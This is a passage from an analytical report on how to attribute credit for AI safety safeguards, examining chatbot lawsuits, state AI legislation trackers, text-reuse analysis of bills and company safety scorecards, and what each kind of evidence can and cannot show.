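Compliance with SB 243 cannot explain the decision, because the law does not make operators turn minors away. It requires them to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to software, to remind those users to take a break at least every three hours, and to keep sexually explicit images from them. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243, partly because he feared it could amount to a ban for minors. If the company's main reason was fear of Californian legislation, the veto should have made it less likely to act. Two US senators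 introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors on 28 October, one day before the announcement. That was too late to have prompted a plan that included a new age-checking system, although Character.AI may have known the bill was coming.

The lawsuits explain the severity of the measure better. Each new teenage user was a possible plaintiff, and SB 243 would soon give injured users in California another ground to sue. But Garcia had sued a year and a week earlier, so crediting that suit alone leaves the delay unexplained. The judge's ruling in May and the FTC's order in September plausibly made the danger look greater by October. The FTC has a strong claim to credit here because the company itself cited regulators. Its claim to credit for OpenAI's parental controls is weak because OpenAI had described them in detail nine days before the order.

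The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI may also have affected Character.AI, which the family never sued. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, referred to OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. OpenAI made that acknowledgement on the day the Raines sued, in a post that it said it had published sooner because of recent cases. Several of these pressures might each have been enough on its own, in which case a but-for test would give none of them credit.

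Journalists have their strongest claim to credit in the case of Meta. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company's internal guidelines let its chatbot engage in "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Nolan recounts that Meta told Fortune the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Lawyers usually get this kind of document in discovery, but Reuters obtained it through a leak, and the removal followed without a court order.

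### The state suits of 2026

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts on 14 October. OpenAI replied by pointing to protections it had already built, including ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections. It automatically places users it believes to be under 18 in this version. OpenAI presents the version as a continuation of its parental controls and age prediction in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

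The eight suits came eight weeks after that launch and cannot have caused it, although the investigations behind them might have. Florida sued in June, before the launch, but two months is a short time to build such a product. The states are asking for penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). If they win or settle, an investigator should compare the order with what ChatGPT for Teens already did, because the states can most safely claim credit for what the order adds.

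### The documents that would settle it

The most useful missing fact is the date work began on each feature. OpenAI's phrase "earlier this year" could mean any date from 1 January to the start of September 2025.

| If work on parental controls began | Who has the better claim |
|---|---|
| Before 11 April 2025 | OpenAI's staff, perhaps reacting to Character.AI or to pending bills |
| Between Adam's death and 26 August | The family, if OpenAI knew of the death or had heard from their lawyers; otherwise staff, journalists or legislators |
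| After 26 August | The Raines, and OpenAI's account of 2 September was misleading |

A design proposal, a staffing request or the first entry in the code would show when work on the controls began. OpenAI's launch calendar from before the filing would be more revealing, because a suit can speed up a feature that is already planned. If the calendar for early August scheduled the controls for December, the Raines could claim credit for up to three months of earlier protection, even though they had no part in the idea. Lawyers' letters to the companies would show whether either had warning of a suit, and the companies' answers to the FTC might contain some of the same history.

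Court files from unrelated cases sometimes contain evidence about safeguards. For example, the Raines' lawyers quote a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation against OpenAI to describe how the company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests.

Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure also produced evidence. In video testimony played in May 2026, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati said that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked if she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

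Murati's account is good evidence that OpenAI had a board that reviewed models before release, and that people needed an excuse to skip it. It isn't evidence of who set up the board or why. She spoke under threat of perjury, but she now runs a competing company, and Musk, whose lawyers were building the case against Altman, owns another. Jurors rejected Musk's suit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but their verdict doesn't help to assess her account because they were deciding a dispute about OpenAI's corporate form, not its safety reviews.

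### How litigation distorts the record

Most cases end before trial, and the evidence in them usually stays private. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others without publishing the terms. If the terms require particular safeguards, the families deserve more credit than anyone can document, but the terms may provide only for money. Judges also commonly let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, so some that the plaintiffs' lawyers have read may never become public.

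Parties trying to win a lawsuit select and describe the documents that become public. The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI removed a safeguard in May 2024 by dropping a rule that ChatGPT must refuse "any discussion" of suicide. The 2022 guideline they reprint is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to answer people in distress with supportive language, which doesn't fit a rule of flat refusal. But the May 2024 instructions did tell the assistant not to "change or quit the conversation", and OpenAI's account leaves that out. Training records from 2023 would show whether the lawyers' description or OpenAI's was closer to what ChatGPT did.

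Summaries of rulings need the same care. Tech Justice Law writes that the judge in Garcia's case concluded that chatbot output is not speech under the First Amendment, but the judge was more cautious. She was not prepared to hold that it was speech at that stage.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also affects credit, though less obviously. It bars plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. Without the rule, companies might delay repairs for fear that a jury would treat them as admissions of fault. Judges can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the company denies it.

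The rule does not stop lawyers from obtaining documents about a fix, but it gives them less reason to ask why the company made it. Garcia sued in federal court, so her lawyers could not have used Character.AI's teen model to prove that the earlier product was defective. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury at issue, so it would not stop lawyers for a teenager harmed by the chatbot in 2025 from using the 2024 changes.

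The Raines sued in a California state court, where the rule is weaker. California's Evidence Code also bars using later fixes to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court held in 1974 that the bar does not apply to strict liability claims, in which the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. The Raines' first two claims are for strict liability, so a trial of their case would be a better place than a trial of Garcia's to learn how a company came to build its parental controls.

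### Testimony to legislatures and whistleblowers

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, while their suits were pending. Lying to Congress is a crime, and their testimony is a dated public record of what senators had heard before they proposed a ban for minors. But senators choose their witnesses, question them for a few minutes each, and seldom have the documents an opposing lawyer would use to challenge an answer. The two parents could describe what the chatbots had written to their sons, but had no way of knowing why the companies later changed their products.

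The hearing may have influenced the timing of OpenAI's announcement on age prediction, which came out the same day. Thirteen days later, OpenAI's launch of parental controls included a supportive quotation from a third witness, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media. An advocate who presses a company in public can also advise it in private, and a hearing transcript would not show that advice.

Employees who speak out know much more about how a safeguard came about. The Raines' lawyers quote one who said OpenAI planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. They also cite William Saunders, a former research engineer who described safety work as rushed to meet release dates and testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2024. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several such accounts agree,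 which makes each more believable, although the employees may have formed their views together.

Insiders who speak out have varying motives. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Others may own shares, have a grievance or face legal limits on what they can say, and colleagues who disagree with them have little reason to go to a newspaper. Insiders also tend to speak up about safeguards that a company weakened or skipped, and rarely to report that a colleague got a safety test adopted. Whistleblower accounts are therefore a better source on who blocked a safeguard than on who built it.

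## AI legislation trackers and policy databases

Court files and insiders' accounts describe a few safeguards in detail. To compare dozens of states over several years, researchers usually start with a tracker, a maintained database of bills, laws or policies. Politicians and journalists quote figures from trackers, such as "over 1,000 AI bills" in 2025, and people often use those figures to argue that legislatures are producing AI safeguards. Whether the figures support that argument depends on what each database's staff chose to count.

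### How the main databases are built

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan body that serves state legislators and their staff, publishes yearly lists of AI bills with their subject and status. It has usually listed bills solely about facial recognition, deepfakes or self-driving cars separately. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, combines five NCSL sources to cover about 2,600 bills from 2019 onwards.

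MultiState, a government relations firm, tracks bills for hundreds of clients, and its AI list combines their different ideas of what counts as AI legislation. The list includes study committees, budget items for AI education, and bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, is much stricter about which bills it includes. Its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) covers only bills that apply to private organisations across many sectors. By October 2025 its directory contained seven enacted laws from four states. IAPP staff also record the kinds of duty each bill imposes, such as assessments or incident reporting, and whether these fall on companies that develop AI or companies that use it. They warn that two bills with a tick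 in the same column may impose quite different obligations.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the annual AI Index. For the chapter *Policy and Governance* (2026), researchers searched the websites of all 50 state legislatures and counted a bill only if its final enacted text included the phrase "artificial intelligence". The chapter's international figures come from the Digital Policy Alert database. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes those figures and describes a mixture of automated searches, AI analysis of legal texts and manual checks.

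The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has run an AI Policy Observatory since 2020. Government officials submit and update much of its policy database, describing their own governments' strategies and rules. A ministry that reports diligently will therefore look more active than one that doesn't.

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, has the most careful coding process. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs it and says it holds more than 1,000 documents. Screeners admit a document if it "directly and substantively" addresses AI, whether or not it uses the term. They exclude bills that mention AI only in passing and general laws that predate modern machine learning. An annotator then decides which of 77 codes apply, covering risks, harms, types of duty, incentives and sectors, and a second annotator checks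 the work.

In Arnold, Schiff and colleagues' *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but it was as low as 0.43 for individual codes, so anyone using AGORA to follow one kind of provision should check how reliable that code is. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that maintains AGORA, says in its *Documentation* that it aims to include every federal law and bill since 2020 but collects state documents ad hoc. It updates the data often, and its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June.

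### Seven totals for one year

Three more counts help show how much the results can differ. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, counted bills for the Future of Privacy Forum. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reported the totals kept at New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, published its own list. The figures below cover American states in 2025.

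| Source | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | Anything related to AI, broadly defined |
| NCSL | 1,033 | | Bills on its AI list |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20, including 9 awaiting signature in October | Bills that could affect private companies' AI |
| Babwah Brennen | | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data centre laws counted separately |
| Stanford HAI | | 150 | Final text contains "artificial intelligence" |
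| Transparency Coalition | | 73 | The group's own list of AI laws |
| IAPP | | 3 by October | Duties on private organisations across sectors |

MultiState counted 1,208 introduced bills and 145 enacted laws, so a speaker can accurately cite either of two figures that differ about eightfold. Gluck and colleagues counted only 210 bills because they left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, farming and public education. These seldom create duties for AI companies, which is why they were excluded.

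A search for one phrase is easier to repeat, but it makes errors in both directions. Stanford's count would miss a law against fake videos that uses only the term "synthetic media", but would include a long law that mentions artificial intelligence once. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data found that "generative AI" and "deepfake" were quickly becoming more common in state bills, so a fixed list of search terms goes out of date. Broader searches return more irrelevant bills. After testing their search patterns against about 650 bills they had classified by hand, the Denver researchers dropped 36 patterns, including "bias", "token" and "temperature".

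Duplicates also inflate the totals. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in both chambers under two numbers, which a careless count would treat as two bills. MultiState notes that 23 states let unfinished bills from 2025 carry over into 2026, so the same bill can appear in two years' totals. Large packages, by contrast, can be undercounted. Digital Policy Alert counts a law once however many AI provisions it contains, but AGORA's screeners divide the annual defence authorisation act into separate documents, so the same act could have one entry in Digital Policy Alert and a dozen in AGORA.

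Even sources that cite NCSL can give different counts of private-sector bills. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, cite it for 589 such bills in 2025. In their supplement, Gluck and colleagues put NCSL's "private sector use" category at 10.5 per cent of 1,033 bills, or about 108. The likeliest explanation is that the larger figure covers every bill affecting private companies and the smaller covers a single subject label.

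The three largest counts of laws, at 145, 150 and 159, are close, but this may be partly luck, because the same trackers disagreed about the year before. For 2024, MultiState counted 99 laws, and the previous edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted 131. The number of laws therefore grew in 2025 by 46 per cent on MultiState's count and by 15 per cent on Stanford's, unless Stanford has since revised its 2024 figure. The growth that would support a claim that state legislators "stepped in" during 2025 is about three times as large in MultiState's data as in Stanford's.

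The subjects of AI laws matter more for attributing credit than the number of laws. By early October 2025, MultiState had counted 1,102 AI bills. About 320 concerned deepfakes, 33 were broad consumer protection bills, and only 12, in nine states, concerned the safety of frontier models. About 1% of the bills therefore addressed the kind of safeguard that safety frameworks provide. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorted the year's laws, 144 at the time, by what they require. Of these, 67 were deepfake laws, 27 contained no mandate, 22 bound only public bodies, and 28 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI. Only two of the 28, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were frontier safety laws.

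### Dates, spread and sponsors

Trackers are good for establishing when somebody proposed a measure. For example, they can help determine whether Illinois legislators proposed compulsory audits before Mythos appeared in April 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, writing before New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, described an Illinois bill, SB 3261, that would have required an outside auditor. At least one Illinois legislator had therefore proposed audits before Mythos. Governor Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, and someone would have to compare the two texts to find out whether its drafters took the audit clause from SB 3261.

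A tracker's rule for including bills can hide the date a safeguard was first proposed. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) lists only bills that have passed at least one legislative chamber, which is sensible for companies preparing to comply. A tracker of frontier AI bills with the same rule would never have listed Senator Wiener's SB 294 of 2023.

Trackers can also show how provisions spread between states. Babwah Brennen writes that California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025. By July 2026, other states had enacted fourteen more, most of which build on those two. Eight came from states where Republicans control both chambers and the governorship, and six from states where Democrats do. Frontier safety laws spread more slowly. Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model, leaving out risk assessments and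 incident reports. A tracker that records only whole bills would either miss what Connecticut borrowed or credit it with safeguards it left out.

Bill sponsorship is easy to record but harder to interpret. Of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, Democrats introduced more than 75 per cent, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 per cent of those that became law. Earlier in the year, before California's governor signed a large batch of bills, the Republican share of new laws was closer to 75 per cent, so a count made in summer would have given Republicans most of the credit. The result also depends on which sponsors are counted. According to Babwah Brennen, 32 per cent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, but only 11 per cent had primary sponsors from both.

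### What trackers leave out

A tracker can show that legislative activity changed without showing why. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 by the same date a year earlier. President Trump's order of December 2025 is an obvious possible cause, since it threatened lawsuits and raised the possibility of withholding federal broadband money. Babwah Brennen checked whether the states with the most broadband money at stake had refrained from enacting AI laws. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million at stake, compared with $742 million for the others. But California was still in session and expected to legislate. Counting it among the states with laws reverses the result, raising their average to $874 million and lowering the average for the rest to $780 million.

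Enactment also doesn't guarantee that a rule is in force. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems, counts as a law in every tracker that covers it. Legislators then postponed its main duties to mid-2026 and, in 2026, greatly reduced its scope. Companies may never have had to comply with the original version. The IAPP's directory, updated in October 2025, still listed an effective date of 1 February 2026, although legislators had already postponed it. None of the counts in the table shows whether a law has been enforced.

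The databases also mostly leave out the other ways safeguards come about. A list of state bills would not include Character.AI's separate model for teenagers, its settlement with the Garcia family, the Federal Trade Commission's orders to chatbot companies, a phone call from a governor's aide, or a bill that a legislator threatened to introduce and then didn't. AGORA's exclusion of general laws makes the project manageable, but it leaves out the unfair competition and public nuisance statutes that California is using against OpenAI. Someone who looked only at trackers would conclude that California could do little about an AI company's security until it passed SB 53.

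These omissions favour legislatures over companies and researchers, and codification over every other stage. The dated history of safety frameworks contains twelve events, from OpenAI's essay of February 2023 to the Illinois law of July 2026. A tracker of state bills could include at most four of them, SB 294 and the three state laws. A tracker of enacted laws could include only the three laws, the earliest from September 2025, when Anthropic's policy was already two years old. Dividing credit by counting entries in either tracker would give all of it to legislators, because these trackers record only legislation.

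The bias also affects comparisons between legislatures, since a state that passes many narrow laws will outrank one that passes a single broad law. Stanford HAI counts 28 laws in Maryland since 2016, second only to California. MultiState's tally of major state actions, which includes regulations and executive orders, ranks Texas, Illinois, New York and Utah behind California, with Maryland outside the top five.

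### Tracing copied text

A bill's named sponsor may not have written it. Text-reuse analysis is a four-step method for finding the source of the wording.

First, the analyst splits each text into short overlapping strings, often of a few words each. For example, OpenAI borrowed SB 53's phrase "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" for its framework, shortening it to "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The statute's phrase contains seven three-word strings, and OpenAI's contains four.

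The next step is to score the matches. The two phrases share two strings, "risks resulting from" and "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Dividing by the nine different strings in the pair gives a similarity of 0.22, while dividing by the four strings in the shorter phrase gives 0.5. The second measure is better for finding a short clause inside a long bill. The phrases share no five-word strings, because OpenAI left out three words in the middle. Local alignment, which biologists devised to compare molecular sequences, allows for such gaps. If each matching word adds two points and each skipped word subtracts one, the phrases score 6 × 2 − 3 = 9, compared with 6 for the longest unbroken match. Comparing every pair of bills this way would take too long, so analysts first use a search engine to find likely pairs.

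The analyst then discards boilerplate that bills share, such as enacting formulas and clauses that preserve the rest of a law if a court strikes out one part. Similar definitions are especially likely to mislead in AI bills. California's legal definition of artificial intelligence closely follows the OECD's, so two states with similar definitions may both have taken them from the OECD rather than from each other.

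Finally, the analyst orders the matching passages by date and treats the earliest as the probable source. The analyst must date each passage by the first version of the bill that contained it. Dating SB 53's duty to publish a framework by the bill's introduction, for example, would place it six months too early.

Comparing the text of bills has revealed a great deal of copying in other fields. In 2016 Matthew Burgess and colleagues described the Legislative Influence Detector, which compared state bills with one another and with model bills, texts that interest groups write for legislators to introduce. They found 14,137 cases of text shared with a model bill and 45,405 of text shared between bills. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight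 years, and that more than 2,100 had become law. Counting sponsors in those cases would have credited legislators with work done by industry groups and campaigners.

The evidence on AI bills is thinner and comes mainly from people reading them side by side. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces the text California adopted, but that most of the other frontier bills of 2026 added provisions of their own. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, for example, would have required developers to publish plans for protecting children. AGORA would suit a proper analysis because it stores many documents as short segments with dates attached, though its staff warn that the copies are unofficial and may be out of date.

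Copied text is strong evidence of a bill's source but much weaker evidence of what caused the bill. The Massachusetts drafters plainly used the Californian wording, but they may have decided to regulate frontier developers first and then looked for a text. Without SB 53, they could have copied New York's original bill, and Massachusetts would still have had a frontier bill, perhaps a stricter one. The match also does not show which state they copied, since New York was about to align its law with California's. Two similar bills can also derive from a third text left out of the comparison, such as the model law Anthropic proposed in 2025.

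A bill can also be influenced by earlier work without sharing its wording. SB 53 codified a practice that companies had described in their own terms, so software that compared it only with other bills would make it look largely original. Like the trackers, this comparison is biased towards legislatures because it covers only legislative documents.

### Trackers of company documents

Adding company documents is a partial remedy. METR keeps a list of safety frameworks, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu assembled the most complete collection, with 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and nine companion documents. The companion documents help trace promises that have moved between documents, such as Anthropic's on security audits. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive,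 so part of the companies' history depends on an outside library having saved it.

Zhu's collection could also help correct the bias in text-reuse analysis. With dated company frameworks and state bills in one place, an analyst could search for copying in both directions. Anthropic's near-copy of SB 53's rule on justifying changes would show a company following the legislature. A clause that appeared in a company's policy before any bill would suggest that legislators had followed the company.

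Coding the two sets of documents the same way would be harder. Zhu sorted commitments into nine categories, including third-party involvement, while AGORA's staff use 77 codes designed for laws. Somebody would have to apply one scheme to both sets to find out whether companies adopted outside testing before legislators required it. AGORA's staff have named major corporate commitments as one of their next priorities, which could eventually make that comparison possible.

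For now, company trackers are much narrower than legislative ones. They cover a few developers' published policies on severe risks, and Zhu deliberately left out system cards. No comparable collection covers safeguards for chatbot users, which companies usually announce in blog posts and build into their products. An investigator dating OpenAI's parental controls has to gather the announcements one by one.

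## Safety scorecards of AI companies

A tracker of company documents records what a company published and when. A scorecard also grades the company against a fixed list of safety indicators. Because grades make companies easy to compare, people arguing about credit are drawn to them. But one needs to know how the scorers arrived at the grades before concluding that a pledge worked because its signatories outscored other companies, or that a regulation failed because a firm in a strictly regulated region scored badly.

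### How documents become grades

The Future of Life Institute published its index in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The fourth edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

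The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed each company 35 questions about matters that firms seldom disclose, such as their ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets for seven outside experts.

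Each expert graded whole domains within their own field, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Home | Founded | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2015 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, owned by Google | 2010 | 2.01 | C |
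| Meta | United States | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 2019 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 2009 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 2023 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 2023 | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the December and July editions, but a C+ starts at 2.3, so its score may have fallen by as little as 0.02. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

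The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little. Because the experts' individual grades and weights are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a change in grade reflects a change in the company or in a reviewer's priorities.

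Some indicators make the index harder to use for attributing credit. Companies can earn points for signing the EU Code of Practice, signing the Seoul commitments and answering the institute's own survey. Using the overall scores to test whether signatories are safer would therefore be partly circular, because signing can itself raise a score. Another indicator covers a company's stance on safety laws, and reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored that bill. The grade therefore cannot serve as independent evidence in a dispute between the bill's sponsors and the companies, though this is no reason to doubt her judgement.

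### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and, using evidence up to the end of 2024, awarded a point wherever they found public documentation from the company that it had met the indicator.

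Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest. In the final scores, the team awarded a point in about 53 per cent of cases. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments, which ask companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams without explaining how.

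The average score was 53 per cent, and individual scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. These averages alone do not show that the pledge worked, or that it worked best on the companies that signed first.

The search for evidence undermines that reading, because the researchers looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before any company signed. A practice that began in March 2023 could therefore earn the same point as one adopted to keep a promise. Extra time after signing is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, because both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments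 better. All 16 companies had signed by the end of the period, so there was no unsigned group to compare them with.

Six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and averaged 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7 per cent, which is below the September group's average. Inflection is an odd case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024, but it is the only company whose score helps separate the effect of signing early from that of membership. Its score does not support the idea that early signing made the difference. Membership might have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, or the members might simply be large developers that already had safety staff.

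Some points took almost no effort to earn. Scores for watermarking averaged 92 per cent, partly because half the companies make no audio or visual models and so passed automatically. Every company also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to the same government consortium.

The average score for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. This is some evidence that the pledge changed little where companies were not already active, but the companies had not promised to publish their security measures and may have had good ones that they kept private.

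Someone could score documents dated before July 2023 on the same 30 indicators and subtract the result from the existing scores. The difference would measure what companies added after the pledge, though not why they added it. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions, for example after six months, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

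### Grading frameworks and transparency

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates the text of safety frameworks. Its fullest published account, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

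The SaferAI researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve. That company would get 54 per cent, three times the median. The ceiling helps in judging how much originality to credit to legislatures, because every provision behind it already exists in some company's document. A law could require much more than the typical framework offers and still only codify existing practice. A legislature would have a better claim to originality if its law went beyond the ceiling.

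The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. Academics at Stanford and other universities created it in 2023. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover topics from the sources of training data to policies for reporting misuse. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies, and its two scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of the initial decisions.

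| Scorecard | What it grades | Scorers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine companies' safety practices | Seven outside experts | 0.33 and 2.66, out of 4.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | Sixteen companies' White House commitments | Two of the researchers, then the team | 13 and 83 per cent |
| SaferAI, evidence from before February 2026 | Twelve companies' framework texts | SaferAI's researchers | 8 and 34 per cent |
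| Transparency index, December 2025 | Thirteen companies' disclosures | Two members of the index team | 14 and 95 per cent |

Companies rank differently on these scorecards. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the Future of Life Institute's index, but one point behind it in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, while Google DeepMind's has more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". IBM scored 95 for transparency but 53 on the White House commitments. Anyone claiming that a law or a pledge made a company "safer" therefore needs to specify which scorecard they mean.

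Agreement between scorecards can also be less convincing than it looks, because scorecards that share evidence or authors can share mistakes. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, though its own experts did the grading. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index.

### What the grades suggest about causes

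The Future of Life Institute notes that none of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and attributes each company's rating largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This could mean that Chinese law produced whatever safeguards the reviewers found, such as labels on AI-generated content, in which case regulators deserve the credit. It could also mean that the law lowered the grades, because companies that must register their algorithms and pass security assessments see less reason to publish voluntary promises, and the index mostly rewards such promises.

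National law alone cannot explain why Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47, since both are subject to Chinese law. Scores differ more among American companies, from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI. Differences within a country must come from something other than its law, or from how the law applies to each firm.

Mistral's last place is weak evidence against European regulation. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ranking does not compare a regulated firm with unregulated ones. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before fines could begin under the Act as passed. Because the law allows companies to keep their frameworks private, a company could comply and still score badly.

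Company age may explain the lowest scores, but it doesn't explain the highest. The three companies with failing grades were all founded in 2023 and may not have had time to hire safety teams, but Anthropic, the next youngest, came first.

Companies' wealth matches their scores less closely. Meta and Alibaba are rich but scored poorly, and Apple came last on the White House commitments. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller, came second and third on transparency.

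Model capability is the most plausible of these rival explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and have the most dangerous abilities to test for. More capable models also tend to use more computing power, which is one of the criteria for whether SB 53 applies, so the companies that build them tend to have more legal duties. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of capability from those of legal duties.

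Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can download a model and add their own controls. The transparency index is a partial check on this claim, because open developers tend to score slightly better there. Mistral still came near the bottom and earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, though the model assessed was not open. Its complaint may be a fair criticism of some of the institute's indicators, but it does not explain the company's poor record elsewhere. Axios also noted that several of the institute's reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI, which may help explain the harsh grades across the industry but not the order of the companies.

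Wan and colleagues argue instead that transparency scores mostly reflect how much each company values openness, because in many areas one company discloses nothing while another discloses nearly everything. If outside pressures determined disclosure, companies would look more alike. This is a good argument against pressures that affect all companies equally, but many pressures affect some companies more than others. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than companies that sell to consumers, and business customers may demand documentation. Wan and colleagues themselves suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but since companies chose whether to sign, this comparison has the same weakness as the one between early and late signatories in Washington.

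### Making grades into causal evidence

Scorecards would be more useful for attributing credit if they were published repeatedly with the same indicators, and if they recorded the date of each change in a company's practices and which law or event came before it.

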